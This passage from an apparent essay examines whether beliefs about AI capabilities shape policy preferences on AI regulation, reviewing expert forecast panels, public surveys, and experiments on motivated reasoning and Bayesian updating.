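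The models then paired each optimistic conclusion about a topic with each pessimistic one. For existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future, this produced 9,182 pairs, and in 82% of them the two conclusions contradicted each other. In each of these contradictory pairs, the models identified the clashing premises and kept only the "roots", the clashes that did not depend on any other. The table gives the average share of roots of each kind. The definitional share was calculated by subtracting the other four from 100%.

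| Kind of clash | Example | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Can good AI systems stop rogue ones? | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | Will very powerful AI arrive gradually? | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Factual | Have people always found countermeasures to new technology? | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | Does a change that is good on average still call for help for those it harms? | 11.1% | 6.7% |
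| Definitional | What counts as a genuine relationship? | about 4% | under 1% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with time to add safeguards, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and leave no second chance after a disaster. Values mattered more in the debate about AI and human relationships, where they made up about a third of the clashes. This was more than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant, and that debate supplied few arguments.

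Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the disagreements were sorted into kinds. The thousands of pairs come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, all by guests whom one host invited. The statistics allow for the overlap between pairs. The paper notes that a project in which opposing experts argued for months also traced the disagreement more to forecasts and causes than to morals.

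These results don't show that policy preferences are unimportant. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why guests argue as they do. A guest who hates regulation is unlikely to give that as his reason for believing AI is safe. Kunda's account suggests he will offer a more respectable reason, such as a forecast that nobody can yet check. The models would classify his forecast the same way as one from a guest with no stake in the matter, so motivated reasoning would produce much the same table as honest disagreement about the future.

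### Expert panels in 2026

Experts' forecasts have changed too much for fixed preferences to explain them fully. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would reach a high, roughly human level moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Different people answered each time, but there was a similar shift in a panel that surveys the same experts repeatedly. In spring 2026, its members expected AI to have a bigger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

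*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. About a year later, Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's models, as Aaronson recounted. That was much sooner than the panel seems to have expected. The paper also noted that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The early proof fits the companies' expectation of fast progress better than it fits the panel's forecasts, even though it would have been easy to attribute the companies' forecasts to self-interest. One result doesn't show that the panel was wrong, because a 60% chance by 2040 leaves room for a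 proof in 2026.

In the same panel, disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Many specialists are therefore less committed to a position than public arguments suggest, so evidence could sway them, and perhaps their preferences could too.

Surveys in 2026 have tended to cover either what experts expect or what they want. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes its ninth survey round, which included a question about when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The answers are predictions about policy, and an expert can expect a restriction while opposing it. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal likewise asked foreign policy experts to predict AI's capabilities and how the world will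 govern it.

By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) covers what 111 national security practitioners think institutions should do, but assumes that AI could be extraordinarily capable. Surveys of people already committed to a cause have a different problem. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that AI safety leaders are selected for high concern, and probably to some extent for expecting AGI soon. The two views may go together in this group simply because of how its members were selected.

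Field and colleagues come closer to covering both beliefs and policy preferences. They asked the same 25 people how AI will develop and about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. Participants were split on red lines, though almost all favoured more transparency. Field and colleagues break down both sets of answers by employer but do not compare one set with the other.

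They also asked what evidence would change people's minds, and 22 of the interviews contain an answer. Some participants named the discovery of new algorithms, which AI has since achieved. Interviewing the same people again would show whether the sceptics have changed their minds or now ask for different evidence.

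## Capability beliefs as a cause of policy views, and causes behind both

Someone may want AI regulated because they believe it is powerful. For example, a hypothetical safety rule that costs $2 million a year and would prevent a $100 million accident pays for itself if the yearly chance of the accident without the rule is above 2%. A voter who thinks models can barely write a working program might put that chance at 0.1%, while one who has read that models can break into web browsers might put it at 10%. They will disagree about the rule even if they care equally about money and safety and neither distorts the evidence.

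Belief in AI's power can also be a reason to oppose regulation, as it is for people who hope AI will speed up medical progress, so the correlation between belief in AI's power and support for regulation could be positive or negative.

### What predicts support for regulation

Most studies of support for regulation measure how harmful or trustworthy people think AI is, and few measure what people think it can do. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which covered 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. The study measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations.

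Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of policy views. With trust and demographics held constant, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI development and 0.59 higher on support for banning advanced AI. These associations are sizeable, but judgments of harm are already close to policy views. The statement about extinction is the closest to a capability belief, since a weak system would be very unlikely to wipe out humanity, but the analysis combines it with the other three statements.

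Trust is a plausible shared cause. People who trusted AI companies saw less risk and were less supportive of a slowdown. Trust in government had almost no overall correlation with support for a slowdown, but it predicted more support once the analysis held trust in companies and in AI constant. People who trust the government tend to trust companies too, but the two kinds of trust are associated with opposite views on regulation. A survey can therefore find no correlation between two views that are connected. Bullock and colleagues say their data cannot test causation.

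Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation, people who saw AI mainly as a risk to society scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Neither people on the left nor people on the right differed significantly from those in the centre.

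People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher than the rest. The questions covered face recognition, deepfakes and whether Anthropic is an AI company, so they show who follows AI news but reveal little about how capable people think AI is. Education mattered more, with a 0.66-point difference between the most and least educated groups.

People in the middle of the scale from opportunity to risk supported regulation least, scoring 0.21 points below those who saw AI as an opportunity. They may expect little benefit or harm from AI and so see little to regulate, which would suggest that capability beliefs influence policy preferences. But some may have had no opinion, and the main analysis included people who failed an attention check and may have ticked the middle of both scales.

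In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. The interviews included a capability forecast, which asked whether AI will produce content indistinguishable from human work. The researchers used the answers to build a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which answers help to predict which others. They report that the forecast explained 0.0% of the variance in whether people wanted legal requirements for AI, while voting intention explained 13.4%.

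This is weaker evidence against any link between capability beliefs and policy views than it looks, because about 90% of the sample wanted legal requirements, which left little disagreement to explain. Support was 94% among left-wing voters, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% among everyone else. Gaps of that size can account for at most about 3% of the variation in individual answers, so the 13.4% presumably refers only to the variation that the network can predict.

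Opinion was more divided on whether the European Union's planned rules were strict enough. On that question, the capability forecast explained 5.0%, and fear of AI becoming uncontrollable explained 87.7%. Half of those who strongly agreed with the forecast that AI content will be indistinguishable from human work also strongly feared losing control of AI, as did 44% of those who strongly disagreed, but only 26% of those who gave milder answers. Some people may pick the most extreme answer on every question, which would create correlations that have nothing to do with AI.

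*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. We would expect this pattern if a striking demonstration of AI's abilities changes policy views. But the survey questions covered AI's effects, not its abilities, and the year's alarming headlines and new bills could also have changed officials' views.

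Support for regulation rose by 25 points among Republican officials and 9 among Democrats, halving the gap. With both years combined, Democrats favoured more of the specific policies, but the two parties had similar expectations of most risks and benefits. The policy differences therefore seem to come mainly from other factors, such as officials' views on the role of government.

Economists and the general public also favour different policies despite similar expectations of AI progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed both groups, along with AI company staff, AI policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers, but only 13.7% supported a job guarantee, which the public favoured. Experts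 disagreed about AI's long-run economic effects mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. People's policy preferences may therefore depend more on the effects they expect from AI's capabilities than on how capable they expect AI to be.

### Experiments that tell people AI is coming sooner

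In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether capability beliefs cause policy views. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups and told three of the groups that "transformative AI" would put people out of work by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three warnings taken together made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change support for policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

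This was a weak test because, as UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports, the warnings barely changed participants' estimates of when jobs would disappear. Only the 2060 warning significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. Also, if the groups were of equal size, the experiment would often have missed a change of less than six or seven percentage points in support for a policy on which people were evenly split.

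Demonstrations may change policy views more than predictions do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment, published by Anelli and others in 2025, in which workers watched videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution, although Battiston and colleagues don't say in which direction. This is the best sign so far that seeing what AI can do changes policy views. However, a translator who watches a model translate learns both that it can do her work and that she could lose her job.

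Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement about AI and automation. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the pessimistic statement also included a promise to protect workers, and the optimistic one a promise to promote the technology, so readers may have been responding to the promises. The statements also differed on whether AI would create or destroy jobs. Very capable AI could do either, so the statements may not have changed beliefs about how capable AI is.

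According to Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko found in 2024 that presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. That message also described a harm, and none of these experiments changed what people thought AI could do without also affecting their fears about its effects.

### Use of AI as a shared cause

Using AI could separately shape people's beliefs about its capabilities and their policy views. Someone who works with a chatbot every day sees it solve problems and has something to lose if new rules restrict it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of frequent users expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 14% of light users and 9% of non-users.

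AI use could produce a misleading correlation between capability beliefs and policy views. In an invented poll, 60% of 500 heavy users say that AI reasons and 40% want more regulation. Among 500 non-users, the figures are 30% and 80%. Within each group, the two answers are unrelated.

| Share who say that AI reasons | Among those who want more regulation | Among those who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
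| Non-users | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Everyone | 240 of 600 (40%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) |

Overall, people who want more regulation are 12.5 percentage points less likely to say that AI reasons, although neither view affects the other. The gap appears because two-thirds of the people who want more regulation don't use AI, and non-users are less likely to say that it reasons.

The real effect of use is probably smaller, because frequent users and non-users in the Annenberg survey differed by only 8 points on regulation, and light users answered almost exactly as non-users did. If we replace the invented 40% and 80% with the survey's 63% and 71%, the gap in the bottom row shrinks to less than 3 points. Use alone could therefore explain a weak correlation between capability beliefs and views on regulation, but not a strong one.

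Comparing people who use AI equally often may remove this problem, but it can create another. Some people avoid AI because they think it is useless, and others because they object to it. A non-user who thinks AI is very capable must have some other reason for avoiding it, and an objection to AI is a likely one. Among non-users, then, those who rate AI as more capable could be more likely to want restrictions, even if the two views were unrelated in the whole population. Analysts therefore need to know whether using AI came before the views or resulted from them.

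Age may also influence both capability beliefs and policy views, and its effect depends on which capability belief a survey measures. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of predictions by the Swedish public, older people tended to expect superintelligence sooner. In the United States, YouGov found that people over 45 rated AI's current reasoning lower than younger adults did, and in the AIMS supplement older people were slightly more in favour of slowing AI down. If older people elsewhere resemble the Swedes, age would link support for a slowdown with both expecting superintelligence sooner and rating AI's current reasoning lower.

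### What would separate the directions

Repeating a survey with new participants is not enough to show whether capability beliefs cause policy views. In the main AIMS survey, the tendency to see a mind in AI and support for banning sentience-related technology both rose between 2021 and 2023, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). Either change could have caused the other, or the same news could have caused both.

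Researchers could interview the same people at least three times and ask about both capability and policy each time. Some people may come to believe, between the first and second interviews, that AI reasons. If they then become more likely to want regulation by the third, the belief changed first. The opposite order would suggest that the preference changed first. Comparing people with their earlier selves also rules out causes that stay constant, such as upbringing, but not causes that change between interviews, such as a new job that requires using a chatbot.

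Careless answers would make it harder to see whether capability beliefs or policy views change first. In the Annenberg survey, people's answers about AI's expected impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 with their answers four months later. A correlation of 1 would mean that nobody changed position relative to anyone else. Some of the change was probably real and some of it noise. Asking several questions about each view and averaging the answers would reduce the noise.

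Random assignment can show more clearly whether capability beliefs change policy views or the reverse. Researchers could show one group a model solving a problem that most people think it can't solve, without mentioning jobs, danger or law. They would check that the group's capability beliefs had changed, then ask about policy. To test the other direction, they could give a second group an argument about regulation that contains no information about what AI can do, then ask how capable AI is. A third group would see neither.

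Such a study would have to be large. If the demonstration persuades an extra 10% of viewers that AI reasons, and one in five of those people comes to want more regulation as a result, support for regulation rises by only two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, each group would need almost 10,000 people, about four times as many as took part in Menon and Zhang's whole experiment.

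## Experiments on how people read data about AI performance

Researchers can show the same numbers to people who already hold different views on regulation and see who misreads them. They use existing views because they can't easily assign people new ones. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) reports two online experiments of this kind in Germany, with 1,692 and 2,464 adults. The researchers preregistered both, publishing their plans in advance. Participants read a small table of results and said which of two procedures had done better. The correct answer can be calculated from the table, so the experiments concern beliefs about measured performance, where Kunda's account suggests that preferences should have the least influence.

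### A table with one right answer

In the first experiment, participants read about a survey of people who had recently applied for a resident's parking permit. Specialised clerks had processed some of the applications and an AI system the others. In one version of the results table, 348 applicants were satisfied with the clerks and 98 were dissatisfied, and 202 were satisfied with the AI and 41 were dissatisfied.

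The AI did better than the clerks. It satisfied 202 of the 243 people it dealt with, or 83%, and the clerks satisfied 348 of 446, or 78%. Anyone who compares only the numbers of satisfied people gets the wrong answer, because the clerks dealt with more people. Earlier researchers had used tables like this for politically charged subjects such as gun control.

Each participant saw one of four versions at random:

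| Labels | First row (satisfied, dissatisfied) | Second row (satisfied, dissatisfied) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Municipality A: 348, 98 | Municipality B: 202, 41 | Municipality B |
| Neutral | Municipality A: 202, 41 | Municipality B: 348, 98 | Municipality A |
| Clerks and AI | Clerks: 348, 98 | AI: 202, 41 | AI |
| Clerks and AI | Clerks: 202, 41 | AI: 348, 98 | Clerks |

The version with neutral labels measures how well people do the calculation when they have no reason to prefer either answer. Swapping the numbers between the rows separates poor arithmetic from bias. If someone who dislikes AI can't work out percentages, they will do badly whether the AI or the clerks performed better. If their dislike is the problem, they will do badly only when the AI performed better.

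The second experiment used the same design for two other tasks. One table compared conventional and self-driving cars by counting test drives with and without a dangerous technical failure. In one version, 75% of the conventional cars' drives and 84% of the self-driving cars' drives were free of such failures. The other table compared psychiatrists with an AI program at predicting whether a prisoner who gets early release will commit another serious crime. Hemesath and Tepe also tested a case about detecting tumours but dropped it because they had accidentally reversed the values and labels in two of the tables.

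Before seeing any table, participants rated their agreement with the statement "Artificial intelligence should be more strictly regulated by the government" on a five-point scale. They also completed a standard questionnaire about their general attitudes to AI. Hemesath and Tepe then scored how congenial the right answer was to each person, from 0 to 1. When the AI had done better, strong opponents of stricter regulation scored 1 and strong supporters scored 0. When the humans had done better, the scores were reversed. For general attitudes, they based the score on the questionnaire's positive items when the AI had done better and on its negative items when the humans had.

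People who saw neutral labels also got scores, calculated as if Municipality B were the AI. Their scores should make no difference to the share of right answers, and for parking permits they didn't.

### Parking permits, cars and prisoners

In the parking-permit case, only 52% of answers were correct, barely better than guessing between two options. People whose general attitudes to AI strongly favored the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who read neutral labels, and those whose attitudes strongly disfavored it were more than 20 points less likely. If people with neutral labels were right about half the time, the first group was right roughly 70% of the time and the second roughly 30%. The distortion was smaller for people with milder attitudes.

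Views on regulation had no clear effect in this case. People were slightly more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their view, but this pattern did not differ significantly from that of people who saw neutral labels.

People could make errors like these if they check results they dislike more carefully than results they like. Suppose a woman likes AI and sees the version in which 348 people were satisfied with the clerks. The apparent result surprises or annoys her, so she works out the percentages and finds that the AI did better. If she sees 348 beside the AI instead, she is happy with her first impression, doesn't check it, and gets the answer wrong. She can make this mistake without lying or rejecting a percentage she has calculated. This fits Kunda's view that people need a decent case for what they want to believe, since the larger number looks like one.

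For self-driving cars, 66% of answers were correct, and general attitudes affected answers about as strongly as they did for parking permits. The result for regulation is uncertain, and Hemesath and Tepe advise caution about it. People did a little better when the correct answer suited their view of regulation. Among those who saw neutral labels, this match should have had no effect, but it went with slightly worse answers.

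Views on regulation had the clearest effect on answers about predicting recidivism, 61% of which were correct. Compared with people who saw neutral labels, people were up to 15 percentage points less likely to choose the right answer when it was unwelcome, and no more likely to choose it when it was welcome. General attitudes showed the same pattern.

The recidivism table also gave people a good reason to question the official answer, because it counted only the prisoners whom the AI or the psychiatrists had expected not to reoffend. In the version where the AI did better, it had made 243 of these favourable forecasts and the psychiatrists had made 446. If both had judged the same prisoners, the AI would have kept about 200 more people in prison, some of them harmless. A thoughtful person could therefore hesitate to call the AI "more reliable", even though its favourable forecasts were right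 more often. Probably few participants worked this out, though some may have sensed that the table left out false alarms.

### What the experiments show about policy preferences

Views on regulation, the policy preference measured here, had a weaker and less consistent effect than general attitudes. This may be partly due to poor measurement. Hemesath and Tepe had planned to combine several statements about regulation into one score, but the answers were too inconsistent, so they kept only the statement about stricter regulation. The combined statements had an alpha, a measure of consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, of only 0.34, and researchers generally want at least 0.7. The positive and negative halves of the attitude questionnaire had alphas of 0.94 and 0.88.

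Random error in a measure like this tends to make its effects look smaller than they are. A person who ticks "agree" today and "neither" tomorrow gets a different congeniality score each time, which weakens any measured link between the score and correct answers. Comparing one noisy item with a reliable questionnaire therefore favours the questionnaire.

Hemesath and Tepe repeated the analysis with another of the original statements, "Each person should be responsible themselves for judging artificial intelligence's benefits and drawbacks". The effects went in the same direction and were considerably stronger, especially for recidivism. But someone can agree with that statement and still want strict laws, and the low alpha shows that the statements did not all measure the same thing. It would also be wrong to choose an item because it gives a bigger effect.

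The scoring also assumes that people who want stricter regulation want AI to lose, though some may want strict rules because they think AI is powerful. If the sample contained both kinds of people, their errors would partly cancel, and the average effect of views on regulation would look small even if each person's view affected their answers.

General attitudes toward AI can't substitute for policy preferences. The correlation with wanting stricter regulation was only 0.31 for negative attitudes and −0.15 for positive ones. The questionnaire also mixes feelings with beliefs about capability, because it covers AI's usefulness and tendency to make errors as well as excitement and discomfort. The strong effect of attitudes may therefore arise partly because people who already think AI performs badly expect it to do so again.

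None of the cases involves a language model or the question of whether a machine reasons. If attitudes can affect people's arithmetic, they could plausibly affect looser judgments such as "it only predicts words", but these experiments don't measure that. Hemesath and Tepe also note that Germans are relatively averse to risk and trust their government and administration, which might make the effects stronger in Germany than elsewhere.

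*Algorithm Aversion is Motivated* (Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina, 2025) found that liberals were more willing to accept AI in policy-making, and judged it more impartial, when the policy leaned conservative than when it leaned liberal, while conservatives accepted AI more when the policy leaned liberal. The researchers suggest that people welcome AI when it might disrupt a policy they oppose. The pattern seemed specific to AI, as it did not extend to other kinds of policy adviser.

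This study measured acceptance and impartiality, not capability. A liberal may want an AI to review a conservative tax policy without thinking the AI understands tax any better than before. Still, the study suggests that people should not be classed as simply for or against AI, since the same person may favour or distrust it depending on what it is likely to change.

### When giving evidence less weight is reasonable

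People can treat welcome and unwelcome evidence differently without being biased. For example, the parking-permit numbers are fairly weak evidence. If clerks and AI were equally good, samples of this size would still show a gap of five points or more about one time in ten. Someone with good reasons to think clerks do the job better could read the table correctly and still think so.

For parking permits, participants chose which procedure was "rated better", a question about the survey in front of them. For cars and recidivism, they chose which was "more reliable", so some may have answered from everything they knew. Hemesath and Tepe did not ask what participants believed about each procedure beforehand, so they could not separate the effect of such beliefs from that of wishes.

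Deciding how much to trust the source raises a similar problem. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI can or can't do a certain job. She then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if AI can do the job as if it can't. Her odds that AI can do the job should rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

If she gives the report only a quarter of its weight, the usual model raises the 4 to the power of 0.25, which gives about 1.41. Her odds become 1.41 to 1, so her belief rises only to 59%. At half weight it would have reached 67%, and at zero weight it would have stayed at 50%. Economists have long used powers like this to describe cautious updating, and *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) derives the power form from a set of consistency conditions.

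She might end up at 59% through wishful thinking, because she fears for her job and doesn't want the report to be true. But she could also get there by distrusting the source, as the economists Noor and Yang (2026) help to show in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. In their model, a person who isn't sure that a source works as claimed mixes two possibilities, that the report is what it claims to be and that it came about in some other way, and applies Bayes' rule to the mixture.

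As an example with invented numbers, suppose an honest laboratory would report success 80% of the time if AI can do the job and 20% of the time if it can't. The reader thinks there is a 45% chance that the laboratory is honest and a 55% chance that it would report success whatever happened. She should then expect a report of success with probability 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 = 0.91 if AI can do the job, and 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.64 if it can't. The ratio is about 1.42, so the report again raises her belief from 50% to 59%. She has followed Bayes' rule exactly, but an experimenter who sees only this change can't rule out wishful thinking.

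In principle, the two explanations make different predictions about surprising reports. Noor and Yang compare a text from a relative asking for money with the same text from a distant acquaintance. The acquaintance asks so rarely that the message is probably a scam, even if a genuine request would be equally good evidence of need in both cases. In the invented example, suppose an honest laboratory would report a sensational breakthrough 0.8% of the time if AI can do the job and 0.2% of the time if it can't. The ratio is still four, so a reader who gives evidence a quarter of its weight still reaches 59%. The distrustful reader barely moves from 50%, because nearly all such announcements would come from a dishonest laboratory.

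However, distrust can itself be motivated. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, the political scientist Andrew Little models how wanting to believe one thing can distort other beliefs that bear on it. Someone who wants to think well of a politician may come to think badly of the newspapers that criticise him. Similarly, a translator who doesn't want AI to translate well may decide that the companies testing it are dishonest. It would then look reasonable for her to discount their results, but she would not have judged the companies dishonest if the results had pleased her.

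Even distrust that follows a bad result isn't proof of a motive. *Reasoning about climate change* explains that if someone is unsure about a source and it contradicts much of what she knows, she may be right to conclude that the source is at fault. The paper also argues that if a link between political identity and judgments of evidence disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs, the link is not positive evidence of political motives.

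Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom a news quiz about politicised topics. Participants then saw an informative but imperfect report about the correct answers and could revise their own. When the report contradicted an answer, they were less likely to change it if it suited their views. People who trusted institutions more showed weaker motivated reasoning, which is consistent with distrust explaining part of the effect, though the quiz can't show whether that distrust is justified. The researchers also compared their results with those of easier quizzes and suggest that harder questions leave more room for motivated reasoning. If so, beliefs about AI would be more vulnerable to it, since few people can judge a benchmark for themselves.

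### Why an observer often cannot tell bias from Bayesian updating

Little has developed the objection into a formal argument, which *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) restates and builds on. People who believe something strongly because they want to will respond to new evidence much like people who believe it strongly because of what they have learned.

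Two people might both put the chance that a model can do a certain job at 20%, one because she has tested similar models and watched them fail, and the other because she hates the idea. Both then read a report that is four times as likely if the model can do the job as if it can't. Their odds rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1, or 50%. If wishful thinking affected only the second person's starting estimate, it can't be detected from her response to the report. Little and Nunnari say that hardly any design could detect this kind of motivated reasoning. They also think it matters less in the long run, because people who give new evidence full weight should eventually converge even if they started far apart.

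A motive that makes people ignore or forget unwelcome evidence does more lasting damage, and researchers are more likely to detect it. To do so, they need to know what someone believed before and after reading a report, and also how strong that person should have judged the evidence to be. For most real information, nobody can determine that strength exactly.

One solution is to use messages that people should find equally believable. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler asked people for a numerical guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. He then gave them a message saying that the true number was higher or lower than their guess, and asked whether the message was true. Since they considered both possibilities equally likely, a Bayesian should trust either message equally, but people tended to trust the one that favoured their party.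 An AI version could ask for the same kind of guess about how many freelance projects an agent can complete, then test whether people trust "higher" more than "lower".

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, used a different standard, based on how people themselves said a fact would affect their views. They recruited 2,000 Americans and asked each about five of nine political issues. On policing, for example, participants guessed what share of the people shot and killed by police over a five-year period were black, according to a *Washington Post* database. The actual figure was 26.4%, and most people guessed higher.

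For each issue, the study then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The control group gave their opinions on questions such as whether police are systemically racist. The information group learned the real figure first. The hypothetical group said what they would think under each of three possible figures, one of which was 26.4%, without knowing which was true.

People in the hypothetical group said the fact would change their views, and their answers differed clearly from those of the control group, who learned nothing. But the opinions of the information group, who learned that the fact was true, were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The gap between the hypothetical and information groups was larger when the fact was unfavourable to the person's political side. The gap was statistically significant on five of the nine issues when each was analysed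 separately.

This design addresses much of the Bayesian objection. People who think a fact is irrelevant can say so in either group, and random assignment makes the groups' prior beliefs similar on average. Lilley and Wheaton also attributed both the real and the hypothetical figures to a named source, so distrust of the *Washington Post* should affect both groups equally.

Some doubts remain. People may overestimate how far a fact would move them, or vary their answers across three hypothetical figures to seem open-minded. Facts unfavourable to one side were also, by definition, further from what people on that side had typically guessed. People who are told a surprising figure is real may suspect the survey of misleading them, while people given it as a hypothetical only have to imagine that it is true. Most of the questions were about opinions and policies, and people may be more willing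 to change a belief about what a machine can do than a view about racism or taxes.

At the end of the survey, the hypothetical group learned the true figures and gave their actual opinions. These largely matched their hypothetical answers to the same question, but on a closely related question about the same issue, the gap was almost as large as in the main comparison. A week later, the gap had grown again even on the original question, though it was still smaller there. People who want to use hypothetical questions to check their own judgment would therefore have to ask exactly the right ones and remember their answers.

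### Reading evidence with a side to argue

Little and Nunnari used the order of information to look for bias. Under Bayes' rule, the order doesn't affect a person's final belief, because multiplying the odds by 4 and then by ½ gives the same result as multiplying in the reverse order. But if people filter evidence once they know which conclusion they want, learning their side before reading the evidence should affect them more than learning it afterwards.

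The experiments used real ballot propositions from American states. In the first, the information that might create a motive was which party's politicians supported a proposition. Whether participants saw this before or after the other information made no detectable difference. In the second, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading four pieces of information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

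Everyone eventually had to make an argument, so the extra difference suggests that having a side changed how people took in the information. Participants also reported their views after each piece of information, and those who knew they would argue in favour drifted towards the proposition as they read. Little and Nunnari estimate that this drift accounts for about half of the extra difference, although they had not planned that analysis in advance. They also tested whether people better remembered information that helped their side, but found only a small, statistically insignificant effect.

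Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. Many people in AI policy also spend much of their time arguing. A lobbyist who knows which side she must defend before she reads a report on a new model may read it less fairly than a colleague who learns which side to defend only afterwards, even if both started with the same view of AI.

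## Solution aversion and the climate debate

Little and Nunnari randomly assigned their participants to a side. Outside the laboratory, a report's recommendation can also lead readers to take a side. Suppose a man reads in a report that the planet is warming and that the government should therefore tax carbon. He thinks such taxes attack economic freedom, so he starts looking for faults in the temperature records. He would not have done so if the report had recommended better batteries instead.

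Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that it explains much of the scepticism about climate science among American conservatives. On their account, conservatives often object less to the idea of warming than to the proposed remedies.

### When the remedy is a reason for doubt

The man might reason that if warming is serious, the state should tax carbon, that the state should not tax carbon, and that warming therefore isn't serious. The conclusion follows from the premises, but he isn't yet justified in being sure of the second premise, because whether a carbon tax is worth its cost depends partly on how serious warming is. He could still accept the finding and decide that the tax is worth paying, that some other remedy is better, or even that every remedy costs more than the damage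 it would prevent.

Forecasts of AI capabilities need more care than claims about current ones, because a policy can affect future models but not today's. Someone who thinks licensing would slow AI development can reasonably expect weaker models in 2030 if Congress adopts it.

An unwelcome remedy is a good reason to doubt a finding only when the remedy is evidence about the motives of whoever reports the problem. Suppose a firm that sells AI safety audits announces that a model can help people build weapons, and calls for a law making audits compulsory. The firm would profit from the alarm whether or not the model is dangerous, so a reader should give its announcement less weight, as with the possibly dishonest laboratory in the earlier example. Druckman and McGrath (2018) point out in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that people may suspect scientists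 of wanting a policy when their findings are closely tied to regulation. Interested parties also encourage that suspicion when the science goes against them.

This exception justifies only limited doubt. If the audit firm would have raised the alarm regardless, its report is worthless as evidence, and the reader should return to what she believed before rather than become more confident that the model is harmless. She should be equally suspicious of a company that warns of AI-written malware and sells software to block it, even if she prefers that remedy.

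### What Campbell and Kay found

Campbell and Kay ran four studies, three about the environment and one about crime. Three of the four were experiments with 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, an account from the researchers' university.

In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market one, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation expected temperatures to rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market remedy. The type of remedy made no difference to Democrats' expectations.

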